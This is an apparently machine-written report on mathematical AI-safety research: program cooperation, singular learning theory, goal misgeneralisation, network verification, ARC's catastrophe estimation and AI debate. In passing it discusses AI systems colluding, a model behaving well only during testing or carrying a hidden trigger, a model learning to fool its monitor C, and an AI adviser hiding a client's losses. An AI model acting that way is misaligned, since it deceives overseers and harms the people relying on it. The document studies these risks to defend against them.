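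Extra information had an abrupt effect. In one set of simulations, the programs required 80% confidence, and the information came from how similarly they behaved. Every population ended up defecting when this information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and cooperating fully when it removed 48%. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they knew exactly which opponent they faced. The precise figures depend on the eight programs and wouldn't carry over to large networks, but AI systems with more information about each other would plausibly find it easier to collude.

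A theorem from the same paper suggests a precaution. If one player can change its behavior in a way the other can't detect, the two can't settle on mutual cooperation, because that player would always gain by defecting. Only one side has to be hidden, so in the company's case, a monitor could read everything about the system it checks, as long as that system couldn't learn anything about the monitor.

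## Learning theory: predicting how a trained network generalises

A neural network, unlike FairBot, gets its behaviour from training. Training starts with random parameters and changes them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Learning theory is the mathematics of what the trained network will do on data it hasn't seen.

The training examples don't determine a network's parameters. Levine cites a theorem that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can match any labels for n data points, where d is the number of coordinates in each point. For 1,000 small photographs of 3,000 numbers each, 5,000 parameters are enough to match even labels chosen by coin toss. So a perfect fit to the training photographs is no reason, on its own, to expect sensible answers about new ones. Networks usually do well on new photographs anyway, so training tends to find good parameters among the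 many that fit.

It matters for safety which of these settings training produces, because two settings can agree on every training example and every test from the same source but behave differently in a situation that neither covered. Developers would like to know in advance which one they will get.

### How much room there is near a perfect setting

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which answers this question for an idealised learner. The theory starts by measuring how many settings are nearly perfect.

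Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss (a measure of how badly it fits) is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. With two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss at most ε fill a disc of area πε. Each extra parameter contributes another factor of √ε, so with d parameters the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2).

Now take a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, when the right output is always zero. Its loss is a²b², up to a constant. The fit is perfect whenever a or b is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross instead of a single point. If a and b both range from −1 to 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is

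`4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε))`

where log is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.0001, this is 5.6% of the square, compared with about 0.008% for the disc. Lowering ε to a millionth makes the disc 100 times smaller but the region around the cross only 7 times smaller.

For a very broad class of losses, the volume of nearly perfect settings follows one law as ε shrinks:

`volume ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)`

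The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is the *multiplicity*. The bowl w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1 and m = 1, while a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A smaller λ means more settings are nearly perfect.

Classical statistics deals with "regular" models, in which the best setting is a single point at the bottom of a bowl and λ is d/2. Networks are "singular", because different settings can compute the same function. In the tiny network, for example, doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged. This is why λ can be well below d/2, and why counting parameters is a poor guide to how well a network will generalise.

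### Watanabe's theorem

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every setting a weight instead of choosing one setting. The initial weights are called the prior. For each new example, the learner multiplies each setting's weight by the probability that the setting gave to that example. Its predictions are weighted averages over all the settings.

The *free energy*, Fₙ, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives in advance to the whole set of n examples, so a lower value means better predictions. Watanabe proved that

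`Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded`

The term nSₙ is the score of somebody who knew the true probabilities from the start, and the other terms are what having to learn them adds to that score. With n examples, a learner can rule out only settings whose loss is well above 1/n. By the volume law, the remaining settings make up roughly n^(−λ) of the prior, and minus the logarithm of that share gives the λ log n term.

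The formula also holds near a single solution, which has its own *local* learning coefficient. Suppose two solutions fit the data perfectly, and one has a coefficient lower by 1. After 10,000 examples, the learner gives that solution about 10,000 times as much weight as the other, ignoring constants and multiplicity. A Bayesian learner therefore favours simple solutions, if "simple" means having a small λ.

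The same number determines how well the learner predicts new examples. For large n, the learner's expected error, which measures how much worse its predictions are than the true probabilities, is about λ/n. A regular model with two parameters has λ = 1, so its expected error after 10,000 examples is about 0.0001. If λ is 1/2, as for a²b², the error is about 0.00005, which the regular model would need about 20,000 examples to match.

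The theorem assumes, among other conditions, that some setting of the model reproduces the truth exactly. Even when that holds, the theorem does not answer the safety question. It describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, and it covers only new data from the same source as the training data.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Gradient descent keeps one setting of the weights at a time and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to lower the loss. The final setting depends on the starting point and the route, neither of which appears in Watanabe's formula. A noisy search plausibly ends up in large regions more often than in small ones, but nobody has proved that it selects solutions as a Bayesian learner would.

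Levine suggests starting with *deep linear networks*, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Their training can be solved exactly under suitable starting conditions. If a pattern in the data has strength s, and a is how much of it the network has learned, then a grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a). Growth is slow while a is near zero, then fast, and it levels off as a approaches s. The network learns the strongest patterns first, so the loss falls in steps with long plateaus between them.

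Levine's open problem is to prove or refute that a suitable version of λ increases as the loss falls. Part of the difficulty is that someone must first decide what should replace λ at a saddle point, where the loss is almost level but still falls in some direction. The network is near such a point on each plateau, whereas the volume law applies at a minimum.

A phenomenon called *grokking* shows what Watanabe's formula leaves out. A network learning to add hours on a clock face may fit its training sums early, fail on new sums for a long time, and then quite suddenly get them right. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact coefficient λ for small networks that do this task. On a clock with five hours, each neuron has 15 weights. Doubling a neuron's input weights and quartering its output weights leaves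 the result unchanged, so one of the 15 directions in which the weights can vary has no effect. Under the paper's conditions, each neuron that does distinct work adds 14/2 = 7 to λ, so a solution that needs fewer neurons has a smaller λ.

This helps explain why a Bayesian learner would prefer a general method to memorised sums. It doesn't explain when the network switches, because the number of examples is fixed during training and so nothing in the formula changes. Cullen and colleagues study the timing experimentally instead, and their estimates of the coefficient track the start of generalisation.

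A small coefficient doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) compares two different kinds of model and reports that the one that memorised had the smaller coefficient. This is consistent with the theorem, because λ/n is the error only for solutions that capture the truth. But it means that measuring λ alone isn't enough to certify that a network generalises well.

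### The coin at the end of the level

The second gap, between the training data and everything else, matters more for alignment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies competently.

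Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal. They formally define an agent as misgeneralising its goal if it earns a low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is more probable under a model of agents that pursue some goal than under a model of programs that pursue none. Somebody has to choose both models before applying the definition, but the claim that an agent has misgeneralised its goal is then exact.

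The agent still gets some coins because they often lie on its route. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, hardly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%.

More varied training helps a great deal. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. But in a maze where a mouse learns to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the mouse stopped relying on the cheese's usual location. They found these amounts by experiment, and no theory predicted them.

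Watanabe's theorem doesn't help with the original agent. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "run right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward on every training level and on every new level of the same kind, so the theorem can guarantee a tiny error on those levels whichever rule the agent has learned. An agent can run right without representing where the coin is, so "run right" plausibly has the smaller λ. A Bayesian learner, which prefers small λ, would then favour the unintended goal.

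Levine reduces the problem to one dimension. An agent is trained in a corridor of ten cells, with the coin always in cell 10. After training, the agent starts in cell 5 and the coin is in cell 2. The question is whether the agent goes right, as it always has, or left to the coin.

Which way a linear policy, which adds up its inputs with a weight on each, moves in the test depends on how the designer encodes the corridor. Suppose the only input is the coin's position minus the agent's. This input is positive in every training example, and the correct move is always "right", so training makes its weight positive. In the test the input is −3, so the agent goes left to the coin. Suppose instead that each cell the agent or the coin could occupy has its own input. The input for "coin in cell 2" is never on during training, so its weight never changes. Training raises the weight on "agent in cell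 5", and after enough training that weight is large enough to decide the move, so the agent goes right.

Nobody knows the answer for a two-layer network. Levine's open problem is to find the probability, over random starting values, that the network moves right when the two rules disagree. The answer should be a function of the encoding, the number of neurons and the share of training episodes in which the coin's position is random. The problem is open even for two neurons and a coin that never moves in training. It would suit a strong AI prover, and solving it would be a small but real advance, although a two-neuron network in a corridor is far simpler than an AI system that uses the internet.

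### What researchers have measured

Outside a few families of models, nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it. They take the trained setting, w\*, draw random settings near it that favour low loss, and measure how much higher the loss L is on average:

`estimate of λ = nβ · (average L − L(w*))`

Here β controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. In the simplest case, where the loss is w² and the draws follow the density e^(−nβw²), the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives exactly 1/2, which is correct.

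Large networks are much harder to sample. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard method can give plausible but inaccurate results with no obvious sign of error. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) also points out that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges.

One way to check the estimates is to see how far a network can be compressed. If many nearby parameter settings give almost the same loss, rounding the parameters coarsely should do little damage. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies saved throughout training. They rounded each copy's parameters more and more coarsely until its loss rose by a fixed amount. Copies with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the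 relationship was nearly linear over selected stretches of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (a perfect line has 1).

That is encouraging, but weaker evidence than the R² suggests. Both quantities generally rise during training, so they would be correlated even if nothing else linked them. Urdshals and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

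Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free-energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, under conditions that hold, for example, when actions have no random effects and some setting of the agent plays perfectly. In place of the loss, their version uses *regret*, the amount by which an agent's average score falls short of the best possible. A simple policy with higher regret can beat a complex one with lower regret as long as

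`(difference in λ) · log n > n · (difference in regret)`

where n is now the number of episodes. With enough episodes the better policy always wins, so a Bayesian learner should move from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones in sudden steps.

The experiment also used a mouse and cheese, but on an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The mouse typically went through three phases. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight for the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average estimate of λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, rising sharply between phases as the regret fell.

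These figures show how the trade-off could produce a misaligned agent. The estimates for the last two phases differ by about 203. Suppose that the estimates are accurate and that heading for the corner lowers the average score by 0.05. A Bayesian learner would then prefer the corner until it had seen about 43,000 episodes. If the designers stopped training before that, the mouse would have learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese.

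The experiment used gradient descent, so it is direct evidence that some of the Bayesian account applies to gradient descent too. But it involved a single toy task, and Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relation between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is still open. The estimates also fell gradually late in the third phase while the mouse's behaviour stayed much the same, perhaps because training was finding simpler ways to produce that behaviour.

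Ji, Wang and Sun's *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026) is the most thorough test on a real language model. They studied how a Pythia model with a billion parameters predicts the right closing bracket in strings such as ( [ ] ). They found which of the model's 144 components the task depends on by switching components off, then tested whether estimates of λ for each component would identify the same ones.

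The two rankings agreed to some extent. At the end of training, their correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the components responsible. During training, when the loss around a component's weights became steeper, the component tended to become more important (a correlation of 0.51). But steepness correlated almost as strongly with the typical importance of components across the whole model (0.50), so most of this correlation reflects a trend that the components share.

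Two of their other findings fit the theory less well. The standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so its estimate is hardly "local". When Ji and colleagues kept to a region where the predictions stayed the same, the estimate kept rising instead of settling on one value as they made the measurement more sensitive to small changes in loss. In that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and at one typical setting the next correction added only about 0.03%. The loss around the model looked more like a valley with many nearly flat directions than like the crossing in a²b².

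Together, these results make it fairly likely that the estimates track something real about a network's complexity, but they don't show that gradient descent picks the solution with the smallest λ. To test that, researchers would need to compare the solution training found with others that fit equally well, and repeat the comparison on networks much larger than the mouse's.

### What a finished theory would leave open

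Much of the remaining work is mathematics. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on λ for networks where its exact value is unknown, and better provers could extend such results. They could also be used to look for a proof that the sampler converges, or to work on Levine's staircase and corridor problems.

Another of Levine's problems is whether a small λ forces a network to use a method that people can understand. Networks that add hours on a clock face often do it with waves, with each neuron handling a single frequency. The problem is to determine whether the exact solutions with the smallest λ are always of this kind, at least near one of these wave solutions. The first case to settle is a clock with five hours and a network with nine neurons. A counterexample would be as useful as a proof, because it would show that a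 network can be simple in Watanabe's sense without using a method that people can understand.

If all this work succeeds, a developer could calculate before training how likely an agent is to run right instead of getting the coin, then vary the coin's position until that probability was low enough. This would be much better than finding out afterwards, and nobody would have to prove things about each finished network separately. But the developer would still have to know that the agent was supposed to get the coin. Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on this theory, expects it to show when to intervene in training but not what the behaviour should be.

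In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. A finished learning theory might have predicted that figure. But whether the agent made a mistake depends on whether its designers wanted lines or yellow things, and every training maze was consistent with both.

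## Trained neural networks: which properties can be proved or estimated

Even when developers can't predict what training will produce, they can examine the resulting network. A trained network is an exact mathematical function. Its parameters are fixed numbers, and it turns an input into an output by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions. (If it also picks words at random, the random numbers can be treated as part of the input.) So anyone who can define a property exactly can write the claim that a particular network has it as a mathematical statement. Developers also have access to the whole function, but they rarely have an explanation of its behavior that is short enough to use in a proof.

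### Why easy bounds are too wide

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to bound each part separately. Consider f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x lies between 0 and 2. ReLU, a standard building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so these bounds place the difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The true range is only 0 to 1. Up to x = 1, the second term is 0, so f(x) = x. After that, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

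The wide bounds are correct, but they allow impossible combinations. To reach 2, x would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second. In a network with many layers, each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's, so the excess can grow until the final bounds are useless.

Verifiers, the programs that try to prove properties of networks, get tighter bounds by keeping track of how each ReLU depends on x. They bound each ReLU above and below with straight lines. ReLU(x − 1) is never less than x − 1, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) is also never more than x/2, so f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. The two lines therefore give the exact range of f, from 0 to 1.

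Straight lines rarely fit so well in a real network. When they fit too loosely to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases. For f, it could consider x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1 separately. Both ReLUs are straight lines in each case, so nothing needs to be approximated. But every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split, and 30 of them can produce 2^30 cases, about a billion. Verifiers therefore use "branch and bound", which splits a case further only if the bounds don't already prove the property there. This often saves a great deal of work, but the problem is NP-hard, so researchers expect no method to be fast on every network.

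### Local robustness and the 2026 competition

A standard property to verify is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For an image x whose pixels are x i, and a limit ε on the size of the change, the statement is:

`∀ y, (∀ i, |y i - x i| ≤ ε) → label y = label x`

Suppose x is a picture of a handwritten 7 that the network labels correctly. A proof of the statement shows that no combination of changes of up to ε per pixel will change the network's answer. But the theorem is only about x, so it doesn't cover a 7 in somebody else's handwriting, or even the same 7 shifted slightly to the left, which can change some pixels by far more than ε. Nobody has a formal definition of "picture of a 7", so researchers use closeness to a known 7 as a proxy.

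An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools faced 3,618 problems on 553 networks in the latest round. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won. It combines adjustable straight-line bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, came second. Only eight teams had entered the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

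The networks vary a great deal in size:

| What the network does | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Detects possible aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifies malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| Classifies small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Classifies photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

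The table lists the network sizes that the organisers accepted, but a tool may have run out of time on the larger ones. Paul Christiano notes in *Returning to ARC* that frontier language models have trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion parameters has more than 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the table.

Even with a verifier fast enough for a trillion parameters, researchers would need to prove a different property for language models than for image classifiers. Changing each pixel of a photograph slightly doesn't change what it shows, so the network should give the same answer. But adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, and then the answer should change. The competition's new specification language allows a wider range of statements, including comparisons between two networks or two runs of the same one. A bank could use it to state that a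 higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score.

Rounding also creates a small gap between the network in the proof and the one that runs. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The difference matters when an output lies almost exactly on the boundary between two answers. Ladner and colleagues now rerun every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdict reproducible, but they acknowledge that a different version could still give a different verdict.

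### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Verifiers mostly treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by first working out what algorithm the network had learned. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's parameters produce its behaviour.) They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to name the largest number in a short list. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so one can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them.

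The longest proof goes through every list. A shorter one can use the fact that these networks give more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight. Roughly speaking, it is enough to check how strongly each number outweighs smaller ones and whether the network copies it correctly.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on accuracy and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. They measured how much computation each proof took and how close its bound came to the true accuracy. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but proofs based on a more faithful account of the network's algorithm gave tighter ones. Interpretability researchers can also use such proofs to test whether they understand a network, because a wrong explanation won't yield a short proof of a tight bound.

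The main obstacle was noise. No network carries out its algorithm perfectly, and a proof has to allow for all the small irregularities pushing the answer the wrong way at once. These worst cases add up across the network. In a follow-up, Wilson Wu, Gross and two others studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as checking every input. Earlier explanations had given no useful guarantee for this problem, so the result is real progress, but a threefold speedup wouldn't make much difference for a language model.

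### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

Irregularities seldom all act in the same direction, so anyone who accepts an estimate instead of a proof can assume that they mostly cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano returned to lead in 2026, is trying to build a theory of such estimates. Wu also works there, as does Jacob Hilton, who made the forecasts about superhuman mathematics. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

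Let M be an AI system, x an input, and C a program that returns 1 if M's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. ARC wants to estimate the expected value of C(M(x)) when x comes from some distribution of inputs. This is the probability of a catastrophic output, and it has an exact value once C and the distribution are exactly defined. Developers would train M to lower the estimate while searching for kinds of input that raise it.

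The usual way to estimate how often M fails is to run it on random inputs and count the failures. Suppose M fails on one input in a billion. A million tests would have a 99.9% chance of finding no failure, and even a billion tests would miss it 37% of the time. But if M handled a billion requests a day, it would fail about once a day. Training has the same problem, because developers can't correct a failure that never turns up.

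Knowing how the network works can help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose somebody examines C and finds that it returns 1 only when three separate conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. A few million tests would roughly estimate each condition's frequency, whereas finding one catastrophe by chance would take about 10^18 tests. The calculation depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If a single hidden trigger in M causes all three, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

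So the method needs some protection against hidden triggers. ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which one of its researchers explains in an overview of its work as never assuming that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour already seen. Suppose a program takes 30 bits and outputs 1 or −1, and it outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs somebody tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average output. A mechanistic estimator that has no reason for the pattern counts those 100 results and treats the other billion or so outputs as averaging 0, so its estimate is about one in ten million. That is far too low if the program always outputs 1, but then the program should contain a reason, and the estimator is supposed to use that reason once somebody supplies it. The caution makes sense for a model that might behave well only during testing. ARC admits in the same overview that it has no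 clear definition of "mechanistic".

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. It considers networks whose input has two parts, c and x. For every network design, according to the conjecture, there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the parameters there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, such that for every ε > 0:

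- G takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, or less.
- For a random c, G estimates the average output over x with an expected squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output.
- G is mechanistic.

The accuracy in the second condition is what 1/ε² random samples would give. The input c is needed because if G had to estimate only a single average, π could simply contain the answer, whereas no short explanation can list the answers for every c. ARC also has a more practical version, in which an algorithm finds π while the network is training, using roughly as much compute as the training itself.

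Because of the third condition, nobody can yet write the principle in Lean, so a proof-only AI couldn't work on it in this form. But particular cases are ordinary mathematics. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves one such case for the simplest kind of layered network, in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before. The parameters are random and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

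A single neuron that computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) shows how the method works. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then 3x₁ + 4x₂ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The neuron's average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. This calculation is exact and takes one line of arithmetic, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.03.

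In later layers the numbers no longer follow an exact bell curve. The algorithm therefore passes a summary of their distribution from layer to layer. The summary includes the averages, how the neurons vary together, and further quantities called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. Keeping more cumulants takes more computation and usually gives a better answer.

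For networks with n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the required accuracy is high enough and that the activation functions are polynomials instead of ReLU. In experiments with ReLU and 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. The most detailed version did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers.

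The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output was the probability of a rare event. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. With that many samples, there is only about a 1% chance of seeing such an event.

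But a network with random parameters doesn't do anything useful, and a model that could cause a catastrophe would have been trained extensively. There is little evidence about trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC has also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the parameters after that layer are trained. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a trained network and pass it to an estimator.

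### A contest that sampling was winning

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd offered $150,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. According to AIcrowd, each entry was a program that received a network's parameters and predicted the average output of each neuron in the last layer. In both main phases, entries were limited to computation equal to roughly 65,000 runs of the network. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and could have AI write the code.

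The first phase used networks of 32 layers with 256 neurons each. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers therefore switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give methods like ARC's a better chance. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the entries that a contestant made with an AI's help, reports that one team cut the error of ARC's approach at 32 layers by 77%. The improved method was still about eight times worse than a form of sampling that spreads its inputs out in a balanced pattern.

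This is evidence that mechanistic estimates won't easily win everywhere, and it confirms what Wu and colleagues had found about depth. It isn't strong evidence against ARC's safety plan, because the contest scored ordinary averages, which sampling estimates well, while the plan needs estimates of very rare events, where sampling fails. It is more worrying that 32 layers of random weights were already too hard for the mechanistic methods, since training adds structure on top of the randomness. Whether any such method can match sampling as the number of layers grows is an open mathematical question, and a good one for an AI prover.

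### Objections to ARC's plan, and its replies

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 published the most detailed criticism. The plan assumes that everything a network does has an explanation, but an explanation has to accept some facts about the training data as given. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. The critic asks what prevents an explanation from also accepting "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, which would leave out what developers need to know.

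In 2026, ARC replied by separating facts about the world from facts about computation. An estimator may learn from data the simple regularity that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", but it has to work out everything that the network itself computes. For example, it should be able to calculate, without playing the games, how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so a method that prefers simple facts about the data would exclude it. This answer is reasonable in principle, but ARC hasn't tested it because ARC first has to explain trained networks whose whole environment is a computation.

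The critic also worried that a search for explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, because a model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. ARC now says that it doesn't need to choose which facts deserve an explanation. It hopes for a single explanation about the same size as the network, and any detail left unexplained would only make the estimator run longer on a particular question. This reply assumes the conjecture that such an explanation exists for a large model, so it clarifies the plan without making it much more likely to work.

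Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn anything from its code except its output for each input. If someone scrambled a network this way, analysing its parameters would reveal no more than running it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. If reliable estimates require this, an outside auditor who receives only the finished network may be unable to make them.

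In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which for a neural network means training it. He gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the plan fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to 12 months. For an alignment research plan, it is unusually easy to prove wrong, largely because ARC replaced the vague aim of understanding networks with a number that people can check.

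### What C(M(x)) leaves out

The formula has a definite value only when the distribution of inputs is specified, and nobody has an exact description of what people will ask an AI system next year. ARC would learn the distribution from examples. It argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, whereas training may have shaped a model to look good to them. That seems right for homework questions but less convincing for inputs from attackers, who look for whatever makes the system fail. The plan therefore includes a search for dangerous inputs.

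Developers can't test a model on some dangerous inputs because they can't produce them. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Developers can still describe this input exactly, as two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. An estimate based on the network's structure could in principle include it.

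No single neuron is deceptive, because deception depends, as ARC points out, on how the parts of a network work together. This makes it hard to define "deceptive" as a property of the parameters and check for that directly, which would be simpler. One could instead call a model deceptive if C returns 1 much more often in real use than in tests. This definition is formal once somebody has specified the two sets of inputs, but it also covers a self-driving car that crashes in fog because its makers tested it only in sunshine, even though the car isn't deceiving anybody. The car and a deceptive model differ in why they did well in the tests. ARC hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, but nobody has yet stated this as a precise conjecture.

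Somebody also has to write C. It could be another AI system that investigates each output for a long time. The probability would then be exact, but only as the probability that C raises an alarm. If M learned to fool C, the estimate would fall while the danger stayed the same or grew. ARC's overview calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the plan. The approach ARC finds most plausible is to rely on what the user would later judge to be good. But if an AI adviser lost a client's savings and hid the loss, and the client rated it highly, a definition of C based on that rating would count the advice as a success.

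## Debate: a theorem about oversight that takes human judgement as given

ARC's formula needs a program C that recognises a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to write one that an AI couldn't learn to fool. Researchers who study AI debate leave human judgement undefined instead of trying to write such a program. They treat it as a black box and prove what a procedure can achieve by asking it only a few questions.

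*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by playing against themselves, as programs have learned to play Go. The person may be unable to answer the original question, and only has to judge the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing.

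### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Suppose a company has 1,048,576 expense claims and wants to know the total value of the reasonable ones. Nobody has defined "reasonable", but the finance director can judge any single claim. One AI, the proposer, says the total is £30 million. Another, the critic, disputes this.

The proposer must now state the running total halfway down the list, say £15 million, and the critic picks one half to examine. If the halfway figure is wrong, the critic picks the first half, which starts from a correct figure (zero) and ends on a wrong one. If the halfway figure is right, the critic picks the second half, which also starts right and ends wrong. The proposer then states the running total in the middle of that half, and the critic picks again. After 20 rounds a single claim is left, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. By then the proposer has said something like "the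 total was £8,214,300 before claim 287,114 and £8,214,360 after it, because this £60 taxi ride was reasonable", and the director judges whether the ride was reasonable.

If the critic plays this way, a proposer with a wrong total always ends up defending a wrong step. If all the proposer's figures are correct, every step is correct too, and the critic has no error to point out. The director can therefore settle a question about a million claims by judging one, although both AIs have to predict how the director would judge the rest.

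Because each round halves the calculation, 100 rounds would cover one of 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. This is the idea behind the 2018 paper's complexity-theoretic claim that a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. But an honest debater might have to carry out all 10^30 steps of such a calculation to know which half to pick, and no AI could do that.

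### The doubly-efficient theorem

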